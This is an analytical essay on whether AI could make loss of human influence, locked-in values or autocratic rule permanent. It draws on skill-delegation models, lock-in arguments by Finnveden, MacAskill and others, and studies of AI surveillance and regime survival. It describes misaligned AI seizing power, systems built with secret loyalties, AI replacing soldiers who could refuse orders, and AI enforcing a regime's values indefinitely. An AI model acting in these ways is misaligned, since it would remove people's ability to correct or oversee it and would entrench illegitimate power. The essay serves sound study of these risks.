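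Park and colleagues put the critical value of K at about 0.85, based on a simulation rather than the equations. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation in skill and delegation, and ran this 50 times for each of 50 values of K. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. Chance variation pushes individuals over the ridge before K reaches 1. Under different assumptions, the critical value ranges from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

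In the simulation, people keep more of their capability if they practise regularly. At K = 0.9, requiring them to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues say that such a rule preserves most human capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of the full level. AI outages in a quarter of the time steps also force people to practise, which raises capability from 0.127 to 0.346.

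Park and colleagues used a two-skill version to test the objection that people who delegate one skill can spend the time on another. Total capability rose slightly while AI was good at only one skill, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both.

### Is the dependent state really irreversible?

Park and colleagues call the dependent state practically irreversible and warn that a society which delegates for a decade could need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equations don't support this at the baseline values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01). They estimate that people would need about 2,000 time units to climb from no capability to half of the full level after AI is removed, but this ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the first equation with D = 0 gives about 92 time units, or less than eight years if a unit is a month. Their sensitivity analysis also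 gives recovery times of only 28 to 78 units.

The larger obstacle is that people have to keep AI switched off, or at least use much less of it, for all that time, even though it does the work better. This obstacle comes from the second equation, and even excellent training programmes might not overcome it.

But the second equation probably exaggerates the trap. The dependent state remains stable even when K is 0, as long as there is some social pressure, so people with no skills would keep delegating to a useless machine because everyone else did. The equations also have no term for how many kinds of task AI can do. Park and colleagues use this breadth, which they call scope, to explain why calculators have done little harm, but it appears only in their simulations.

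The data test only part of the model. Park and colleagues chose forgetting rates to match four studies of skill loss, among students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation. Each study had one observed decline and its own rate, so any such decline could be matched. They also fitted the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The equation accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.946). But this result concerns the internet rather than generative AI, and it can't show that technology caused the declines.

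The second equation, which contains K, was not used in that fit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not two stable states or a critical threshold, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

### How output could hide the change

In both models the quantity that collapses is influence or skill, and the public might be watching something else. Park and colleagues leave productivity for future work, but it is easy to add. Suppose people do their share of tasks at quality H and AI does its share at quality K. Then total output is

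output = (1 − D)H + DK

With K = 0.98, output is 1 in the autonomous state and 0.98 in the dependent state. Human capability has fallen by 100 percent but output by only 2 percent, and a slightly better AI would make up the lost output. The full loss would appear only when people tried to take the work back, because output would then fall to almost nothing.

The transition is smooth only if people delegate faster than they lose skill. If they delegate half their tasks and have already lost half their skill, output drops to 0.74, and people will probably notice. If they delegate 95 percent while their skill is still at 0.9, output is about 0.98.

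Reversal can also suddenly become much harder while output barely changes. In the one-equation model, a society just short of the threshold can move away from it by raising r slightly. Once x has settled in the bad state, r has to rise by about 0.77, from −0.385 to +0.385, to reverse the change. If AI has kept production going in the meantime, economic statistics may show no break.

### Does society follow equations like these?

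The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ is useful because it is one of the simplest with two stable states. If influence instead followed dx/dt = r − x, which like many equations has only one, it would fall when r fell and return when r recovered. Nobody has derived either model from observations of how people gain and lose influence, and a researcher who watched only the decline would find it hard to tell which one applied. The difference is clearest when people try to reverse the decline, and by then it may be too late for the knowledge to help them.

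It is also unclear what to put on the axes. In *An Exploratory Framework for the Empirical Measurement of Resilience*, Cumming, Barnes and colleagues (2005) stress that it is far from obvious which variables determine the resilience of a complex system. They begin by asking which features a society must keep to remain the same society, and they accept that the answer depends on people's values. Without agreement on those features, a number such as 0.385 or 0.85 doesn't correspond to anything a government could monitor.

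Influence depends on more than skill. People can be capable of governing and still lack the authority to do it. A model with a single variable also cannot represent feedback between the economy, culture and the state. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from handing over authority to permanent disempowerment needs its own argument, and the skill model supplies part of the argument for one of those steps.

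Ecologists have also seen systems escape apparent traps. Holling at first thought managed forests and fisheries had a growing pathology, in which ecosystems became fragile, agencies short-sighted and industries dependent. By the 1980s he saw this as a passing phase that a sudden burst of learning could end. But in his account a crisis came before any reform, and unexpected outside events typically triggered that crisis. People who lose influence while living well might never have one.

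### A race between reversal and closure

A simpler calculation avoids thresholds in x altogether. Suppose people can still reverse a change for the next n years, and each year there is a chance p that they do so. If the chance is the same every year and does not depend on earlier failures, the probability that the window closes with the change still in place is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a society has a 5 percent chance each year of reversing the change and a ten-year window in which to do it, the chance of no reversal in that time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With a 15 percent yearly chance, the risk is about 20 percent. A society can therefore greatly improve its prospects without making reversal likely in any particular year. It could also try to keep the window open longer. Starting from 5 percent and ten years, doubling the window reduces the risk to 36 percent, and doubling the yearly chance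 reduces it to 35 percent.

These percentages are invented, and assuming a constant, known chance is optimistic. Suppose people think the yearly chance of reversal is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. The average is still 5 percent, but the probability that a ten-year window closes without a reversal rises from 60 to 67 percent, because in half the cases reversal never happens, however long people wait.

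The chance of reversal may also shrink as people lose the skills and authority they would need to reverse the change. Suppose the annual chance starts at 15 percent and falls by a fifth each year. After ten years there is a 50 percent probability that nobody has reversed the change, compared with 20 percent if the annual chance had stayed at 15 percent. Even with unlimited time, that probability never falls below about 46 percent. Reversal becomes a little less likely each year, with no particular day on which it becomes impossible.

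## Could AI make values or institutions permanent?

Somebody can also deliberately take away people's chance to reverse a change. Many rulers have wanted their laws or beliefs to last forever, but none has had the means. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could provide the means. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

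Finnveden and colleagues claim that, with such AI, an institution could pursue its founders' goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it, and they allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could never change themselves.

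### How an institution might keep its goals

The founders need a record of their goals that can settle cases they never thought of. Written records leave out too much to do this. For example, nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology raises, because they recorded too few of their views. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, such as digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length. Anyone with a hard case could start up a stored mind and ask it.

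AI systems would also have to carry out the answers. Human institutions rely on people whose aims differ from the founders', but AI that shared the institution's goal could do all the policing, soldiering and power generation. This requires solving the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easy version, because human-level AI would be enough. The AI could be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban faster rivals, and the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'.

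A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and computers can keep digits intact by comparing copies. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption every year, independently of the others, and that machines compare the copies once a year and repair any that differ from the majority. The chance that most of the copies are corrupted in the same year is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 3 million with seven, so each extra pair cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold.

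Error correction protects stored data and running programs, but it doesn't prevent the values of a correctly functioning system from changing. AGI would have to keep learning about the world, and this could shift its values if they are mixed up with its habits of thought, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this drift. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for every important decision, reset its working systems often, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and have them vote. As a last resort, it could forbid its systems to think about topics that destabilize them, or stop all philosophical and technological progress.

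The institution also has to keep others from overthrowing it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice in daily life. When an ordinary state stagnates, its people can emigrate, other states may invade or overtake it, and more successful societies give reformers something to copy. For example, Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton has no neighbours to prompt such changes. Bostrom thinks it is more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and that it "might be perpetually stable."

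Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a loyal AI watches each human all the time. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades, the yearly cost per person would be about $2,400 at the slowest rate and about $1 at the fastest. They doubt that a dominant institution would need nearly this much surveillance.

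They call their arguments about storage and dominance solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could simply stagnate. They give at least a 20 percent chance that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible.

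### Events that could settle the long-term future

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further and argues that lasting effects are reasonably likely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) responds to the view that the effects of anything we do now, short of preventing extinction, will "wash out" over long periods. History seems to support that view, because civilization has been in constant flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, and then it settles in one slot. Whether civilization keeps changing depends, he argues, on whether the causes of the flux continue.

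Several of those causes are limits on what people can control. People die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind change. MacAskill expects AGI to loosen each of these limits. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, the copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. People might design new beings to share their outlook, or edit their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that believers could alter their children's beliefs too, and that a country could commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack, even if doing so would harm the country itself.

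Disruptions from outside also cause change, but these could end. Once a society has invented nearly everything it can, new inventions stop upsetting the order, and a world government would have no competitors. If defence becomes much easier than attack, whoever holds a territory can keep it, which could make the first division of space between different groups permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect defence to have this advantage in star systems, including that a target light-years away is hard to hit and that a defender could put up dust clouds.

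In some of the cases MacAskill considers central, the people in charge could change the arrangement at any time but never do. It is then never reversed, even though in one sense it could be.

MacAskill also challenges people who think extinction is the only event that could have such lasting effects. He argues that a misaligned AI that took over would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who thinks this would make the long-term future worse already accepts that the kind of civilization that exists can matter for a very long time, so they need a special reason to deny that a human dictatorship could have such effects. This is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover but not about lock-in, though it doesn't work against those who worry about neither.

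MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. A one-in-three chance that events this century settle that value completely, and a two-in-three chance that they settle none of it, would give the same figure. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction, which, like MacAskill's estimate, is a judgment rather than a calculation.

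### How low would the yearly risk have to be?

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ from the previous section also gives an institution's chance of surviving for n years, if p is its yearly chance of ending from any cause.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | Practically 0 |
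| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

For an institution to have even odds of lasting a million years, its chance of ending each year must therefore be below about 7 in 10 million. An institution with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year would seem permanent to everyone who lived under it, but it would almost certainly end long before a million years had passed. The difference hardly matters to its subjects, for whom even a thousand years of bad government would be too long, but it matters for claims about humanity's whole future.

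When the risks from different causes are small, they roughly add up, so one cause can make the total too high. Natural disasters alone might do this. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year, which is already too high. But they argue that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and that AI needs neither crops nor, if it has nuclear power, sunlight. If this cut the risk tenfold, the chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years would be 90 percent.

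Copying could also push the risk low enough. In the invented example above, seven copies reduced the yearly chance of losing the majority to about 3 in 10 million. But that figure holds only if the copies fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fault that affects every copy, such as a bad software update, adding copies can't reduce the total risk below about 1 in 10,000. Loyal AI systems that all came from the same original would similarly share its flaws.

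Longer lives would probably extend dictators' rule less than people expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about 4 years longer without ageing. A dominant institution would face no risk from rivals, but nobody knows how large its remaining risk of failure would be. Measuring that risk by observation would take too long. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of failure is below 7 in 10 million, observers would need more than 4 million years of operation without a failure. The institution could run many fast simulations instead, but they would cover only situations its testers had thought of.

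### Does anything last for ever?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that states have fallen because of foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion, and that AGI or a world government could weaken every one of these causes. Past collapses, such as the end of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, are therefore good evidence about the yearly risk of collapse for institutions that depend on people and have neighbours, but much weaker evidence about the risk for an institution without those vulnerabilities.

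As with the yearly chance of reversal, averaging over uncertainty gives the wrong answer. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the yearly chance of ending is 1 in 100, and 10 percent sure that it is 1 in 10 million. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 9 percent, almost all of it from the case in which the risk is tiny. Averaging the two yearly chances first gives a figure close to 1 in 100, which would leave almost no chance of lasting that long.

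The risk of losing power need not stay constant, either. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity" at which rulers use each period of security to prepare a longer one, so that 10 years in power help them secure another 20, then another 40. If they have a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage, they have about a 42 percent chance of completing the 17 stages needed to pass a million years. If the chance of failure also halves from each stage to the next, their chance of never failing is about 90 percent. If the yearly risk instead stayed at its first-stage level of about 0.5 percent, they would have almost no chance of lasting even two thousand years. Such long rule therefore depends on the risk continuing to fall, and no ruler has yet shown that it can.

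The argument that nothing lasts forever also applies to open societies. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, points out that an open society has to avoid lock-in again and again, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to bring it about. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63 percent.

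### Would the machines stay faithful?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality brings stable values. He observes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "rots." The comparison is not exact, because an institution that relies on AI could restore its original systems from a backup, while a city cannot bring back its founders. Still, programs often rot because everything around them changes, and restoring the original does not help with that. The institution would have to update its systems, which risks letting its values drift, or prevent the world around it from changing, which might leave it unable to cope with a new threat.

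If the AI that enforces a constitution drifts toward other goals, the founders' values lose their hold, but the people living under it do not necessarily regain any influence. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment proves too hard, misaligned AI will end up in charge rather than humans. The yearly chance that a particular set of values ends could therefore be quite high while the chance that people regain influence is very low. The objection that successor systems may not stay aligned is thus a strong reason to doubt that values would be permanent, but only a weak reason to doubt that humans could lose control permanently.

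Even a perfectly preserved rule needs interpretation. Suppose a constitution requires democratic decisions, and a century later somebody makes a million copies of one digital person. The text does not settle whether the copies get a million votes or one between them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest asking many fresh copies of the stored mind, each given a different summary of the facts. That would remove much of the random variation in the answers but not a bias that all the copies share. They concede that whether a change counts as drift or as a sensible response to new information depends on the goal. They also raise the possibility that any institution willing to think hard about ethics would end up with similar values. If so, most sets of values would last only in institutions unwilling to do that thinking.

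People disagree partly about how much values or institutions can change and still count as permanent. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may prove to have fixed some of their values for a very long time, because those values have lasted in the Constitution for over 250 years in a "modified but recognisable form." But someone could also take the modifications as evidence that values do not stay fixed.

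### Rivals, and lock-in that people want

Karnofsky thinks military competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. It could still end if one country got AGI a few months early and used it to gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress, or if the major powers agreed to divide up space and kept the agreement. Even if competition continues, its results may be predictable. Constant pressure could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except compete for resources, which would be a fixed outcome that nobody chose. Karnofsky is "far from confident" in this reasoning and calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of a longer argument.

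Hanson expects that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to saying lock-in could last "forever," but it could still last about that long.

Some lock-in might also be good. Many people would like to make basic human rights permanent, or to rule out forever the use of weapons that could end civilization. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that society may need to fix some institutions in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

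Hanson has identified a real danger. AI police that ensure elections take place could prevent them just as reliably if whoever controls their instructions wanted that. A sunset clause, which makes a rule lapse unless people renew it, would make such a system somewhat less stable but give people a way to end it.

### The values of today's models

The documents that shape the values of current AI models are easy to revise. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version reorganizes the guidance around underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), and drops much of the detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Anthropic announced a new version of its equivalent document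 in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

So developers have not locked in their models' values and can still change them. Others may not be able to, because OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which other companies and users give instructions. A revised Spec may also keep much the same values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them philosophically and practically similar.

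Revising a document does not automatically change the model, either. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the update to its Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise says that the model's behaviour might not always match the ideals it sets out. A company cannot make values permanent if it cannot yet reliably give them to a model, which is some protection for now. Better alignment methods would weaken that protection, but they would also make harmful values easier to correct.

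Values might also become hard to change even while the document stays open to revision. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which values set by a developer keep pulling different subcultures together, even when people have little influence on one another. Change slows further in the model because institutions shape users, users shape AI and AI shapes institutions. These results come from equations, so they don't show whether using AI actually narrows people's opinions.

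### A regime with its own recovery capacity

The regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe would itself be able to recover from a lot of damage. It could spread the information, AI systems and resources needed for recovery across the Earth, and replace each site as it failed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy it. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's thought experiment, a supervolcano eventually kills everyone under a surveillance state. An AI regime with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could keep running after such an eruption until the ash cleared.

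Suppose a disaster destroys 999 of a regime's 1,000 sites, but the last one still holds the constitution, the minds that interpret it and the designs for the machines that enforce it. Once the regime has rebuilt its power stations and factories, it can rebuild its police and again enforce the ban on changing the constitution. An engineer would consider this an excellent recovery, but anyone hoping to use the disaster to escape the regime would have only until the repairs were finished.

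## Could AI close off the ways in which entrenched rulers lose power?

Real autocracies are far more fragile than a hypothetical regime that preserves its constitution for a million years. They usually fall because soldiers, officials, crowds or foreign armies turn against the ruler. AI could entrench a ruler only if it replaced these people, controlled them or left them too weak to remove the ruler.

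### How autocracies have ended

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader, which happens about half the time. Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak replaced the assassinated Anwar Sadat. The median regime lasted 14 years. For military regimes and personalist ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments, the median was 8 years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2 percent chance of ending each year.

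Coups end around a third of autocracies and elections around a quarter, according to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of the book *How Dictatorships Work*. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers a longer period and includes democracies, with data on more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016. These regimes most often ended through coups or through changes that the people in power directed themselves. Wars between states ended more regimes than popular uprisings did, and the natural death of a leader was the rarest cause listed.

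These proportions change over time. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count leaders rather than regimes. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office fell to a military coup, but in the decade to 2012 fewer than 10 percent did. The share who left amid a revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. The rest left through civil war, elections, term limits or death in office. The figures predate the coups in West Africa since 2020.

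More than half of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, as in Iran in 1979. Democracy followed in nearly three-quarters of cases where an election or a rule change by insiders ended the regime, but in fewer than one in five where force did.

As a rough calculation, a median regime lifespan of 14 years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of losing power of about 4.8 percent. If AI ruled out coups and nothing else changed, the risk would fall by a third and the median would rise to about 21 years. If it also ruled out defeat in elections, the median would be about 34 years. To have even odds of lasting a century, a regime would need a yearly risk of 0.7 percent, so AI would have to remove about six-sevenths of the risk. Even odds of lasting a million years would require a risk about 70,000 times lower than the typical one. The gains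 might be smaller than these figures, because opponents who cannot stage a coup may turn to revolt.

### Soldiers and police who can refuse orders

A coup needs armed insiders, and a revolt has a much better chance if soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite scholars who think the relatively professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown during the Arab Spring. Syria's largely clan-based and highly loyal security services defended the regime.

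AI can help rulers monitor their own forces. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with the loyalty of subordinates among AI's main advantages for autocrats. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes Han Zhang's idea of a "two-layer panopticon". Information alone does not stop a protest, so rulers need local police and other street-level agents to act on it. In the past, rulers could hardly tell whether those agents were patrolling and reporting. Digital tools can add a second layer of surveillance, over the agents.

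AI monitoring makes it harder for one police officer to shirk. It helps less if a whole division mutinies, because a ruler who can see the mutiny still needs people to put it down. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) treats this reliance on people as the central weakness of AI-assisted repression, because "seeing is not enforcing" and enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived through live ammunition and foreign militias rather than its cameras, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. These were the largest protests since 1979, and a government whose armed men obeyed was able to survive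 them. Machines that could do the same work and could not refuse would remove one of the main things such a government has to fear, which is that its armed men will disobey.

Whether AI can prevent coups and revolts depends mostly on whether machines can use large-scale force in the streets without human operators who might refuse orders. Surveillance systems do not yet do this.

Replacing soldiers with AI could also make coups easier for whoever controls the AI. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust with weapons. A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. An established dictator would face some of the same dangers from engineers and suppliers.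 Dictators often protect themselves by balancing rival groups, including factions of the army, against one another. But if every unit runs copies of the same model, a single change to the model's instructions could turn all the units against the dictator at once.

The dictator can guard against this, since a few dozen engineers are easier to watch or bribe than a whole officer corps. An AI with goals of its own is harder to deal with. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because they cannot threaten an AI into obedience or inspire its loyalty. A reader commenting on Forethought's paper adds that anyone who relies on AI to seize power makes it easy for a misaligned system to take that power instead. These risks give a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but the population would still have no say if an AI took the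 dictator's place.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy keep control. It compares Chinese prefectures, quarter by quarter, using records of local unrest and of government contracts for facial-recognition AI. The data cover 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

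Police forces bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to measure whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which governments don't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a protest also takes place nearby. The researchers predicted unrest from these conditions, then tested whether weather favourable to protest led to fewer protests where the police already had more AI than where they had less.

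Protest-friendly weather went with a smaller rise in unrest where police had more AI. With an average stock of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in such weather went with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, unrest rose by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

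The estimate is imprecise. With all the controls included, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and police forces that invest in AI may also do other things to prevent protest. The result held when Beraja and colleagues checked some of these other factors, including police hiring and past unrest.

The study measures protests, not whether the regime survives. A quarter fewer protests on days that favour them need not mean a quarter less chance of a revolution, and Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. That is a small step towards needing fewer people, though the officers at desks could still refuse to cooperate.

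Government demand also improved the technology. Two years after winning its first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49 percent more software. Such contracts also tripled the likelihood that a firm would start to export. Other governments are keen buyers. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper, attributes the technology's appeal to a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

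### Can rulers trust what their systems tell them?

Dictators have always had trouble finding out what is going on. Local officials hide bad news for fear of punishment, according to another review of *How Dictatorships Work*, published in The Geopolitics. The book argues that rulers hold local elections partly to find out which officials are failing. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI hides this lack of information without solving it, because officials and vendors distort the data that go into the system and leaders then mistake the output for knowledge.

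Anastasopoulos and Lian mainly argue that prediction errors create a problem for autocrats that no amount of computing power can remove, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Suppose a city has a million people, of whom 100 are genuine threats to the regime, and an AI system classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It flags 99 of the threats along with 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags are dangerous. If the police act on every alarm, they create thousands of grievances, but if they raise the threshold for an alarm, they miss more real threats.

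A more accurate test, or a second test, could greatly reduce the number of innocent people the police flag by mistake. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are threats. A test that was 99 percent accurate would flag about 99 of them, along with about 10,000 innocent people. At 99.99 percent accuracy, it would flag only about 100 innocent people. The police could also run a second test on everyone the first one flags. If the second test was also 99 percent accurate and its errors were independent of the first, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people would remain. Those 10,000 extra checks are expensive with human investigators, but AI could do them cheaply. The errors would probably not be independent, though, since a person who looks suspicious to one system may look suspicious to another for the same reason.

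The dilemma also depends on grievances being able to hurt the ruler, which they can while angry people can strike, protest or win over soldiers. If AI had already closed off those routes, a ruler could arrest thousands of innocent people by mistake and lose very little.

The problem of distorted data is harder to fix. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma." People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the data used to train the AI contain less information. In an experiment with data on censorship in China, AI censored less accurately where there had been more past censorship and repression. Accuracy dropped further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, so the system may be least reliable when a ruler most needs it. More data did not easily solve the problem.

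China's zero-covid policy shows how digital surveillance can help rulers suppress protest and how it can fail. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, in 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest against a banking scandal. This showed that the codes could be used as a political tool and added to public anger. That November, people in several cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, and a surveillance system designed to identify individuals worked poorly against a mass protest. The government soon dropped most of its covid restrictions, but it also detained some of the protesters, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

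This is consistent with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect, which could be enough to deter small protests. It is much worse at picking out future rebels from the whole population. Suppressing small protests could even make a large one harder to foresee, since rulers would have fewer signs of how angry people were. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* similarly suggests that tools of control may create the discontent they are meant to suppress.

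Propaganda raises the same difficulty. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that when people believe AI sees everything, they censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor. This fear weakens once people have seen the system fail. Self-censorship also makes the population appear loyal, so the ruler cannot tell how many people really are.

### Succession and the need for workers

In the chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats succession as central to whether totalitarian rule could last. Totalitarian states have so far been short-lived, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent or an accident. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), he points out that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity." But while free countries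 exist, a totalitarian state has to expose potential successors to them, and what they see can destroy their faith in the system.

The data on regimes fit this argument only partly. A leader's natural death rarely ends a regime. Mao's death did not end the Communist Party's rule, but the party governed differently afterwards. Such a change can matter enormously to people living under a dictatorship, even if they still cannot remove their rulers.

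AI could make a softening of this kind less likely. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and objectives in a lasting AI system that would act as a faithful successor. This approach faces the same problems of drift and interpretation as any attempt to store values. The AI would also need real authority over the human heirs, who could otherwise ignore it, just as Deng set aside much of what Mao had wanted.

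Most rulers also depend on workers, who pay taxes and can strike. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, predicts that replacing human labour will concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist. A government that drew its income from automated industry could ignore a general strike that would have brought down earlier governments.

Economic growth may also help rulers. Djuve and colleagues found robust evidence that regimes are more likely to break down in poor countries and in countries with slow or negative growth. If AI made an autocracy richer, it would presumably make it more stable too, even if it replaced no police officers. Conversely, *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that a regime that justifies itself by delivering prosperity has little else to offer when times are bad.

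Some oil-rich states, such as Kuwait and Qatar, charge no income tax on wages, but they still need people to run their oil fields, ports and police forces. No state has yet managed without human workers, so nobody has tested the argument about strikes directly. In a highly automated economy, the power to strike might at first remain with the technicians who run power stations and data centres. They could do serious damage by stopping work, but there would be few of them, and the ruler could afford to pay them well until AI could do their jobs too.

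### Foreign rivals

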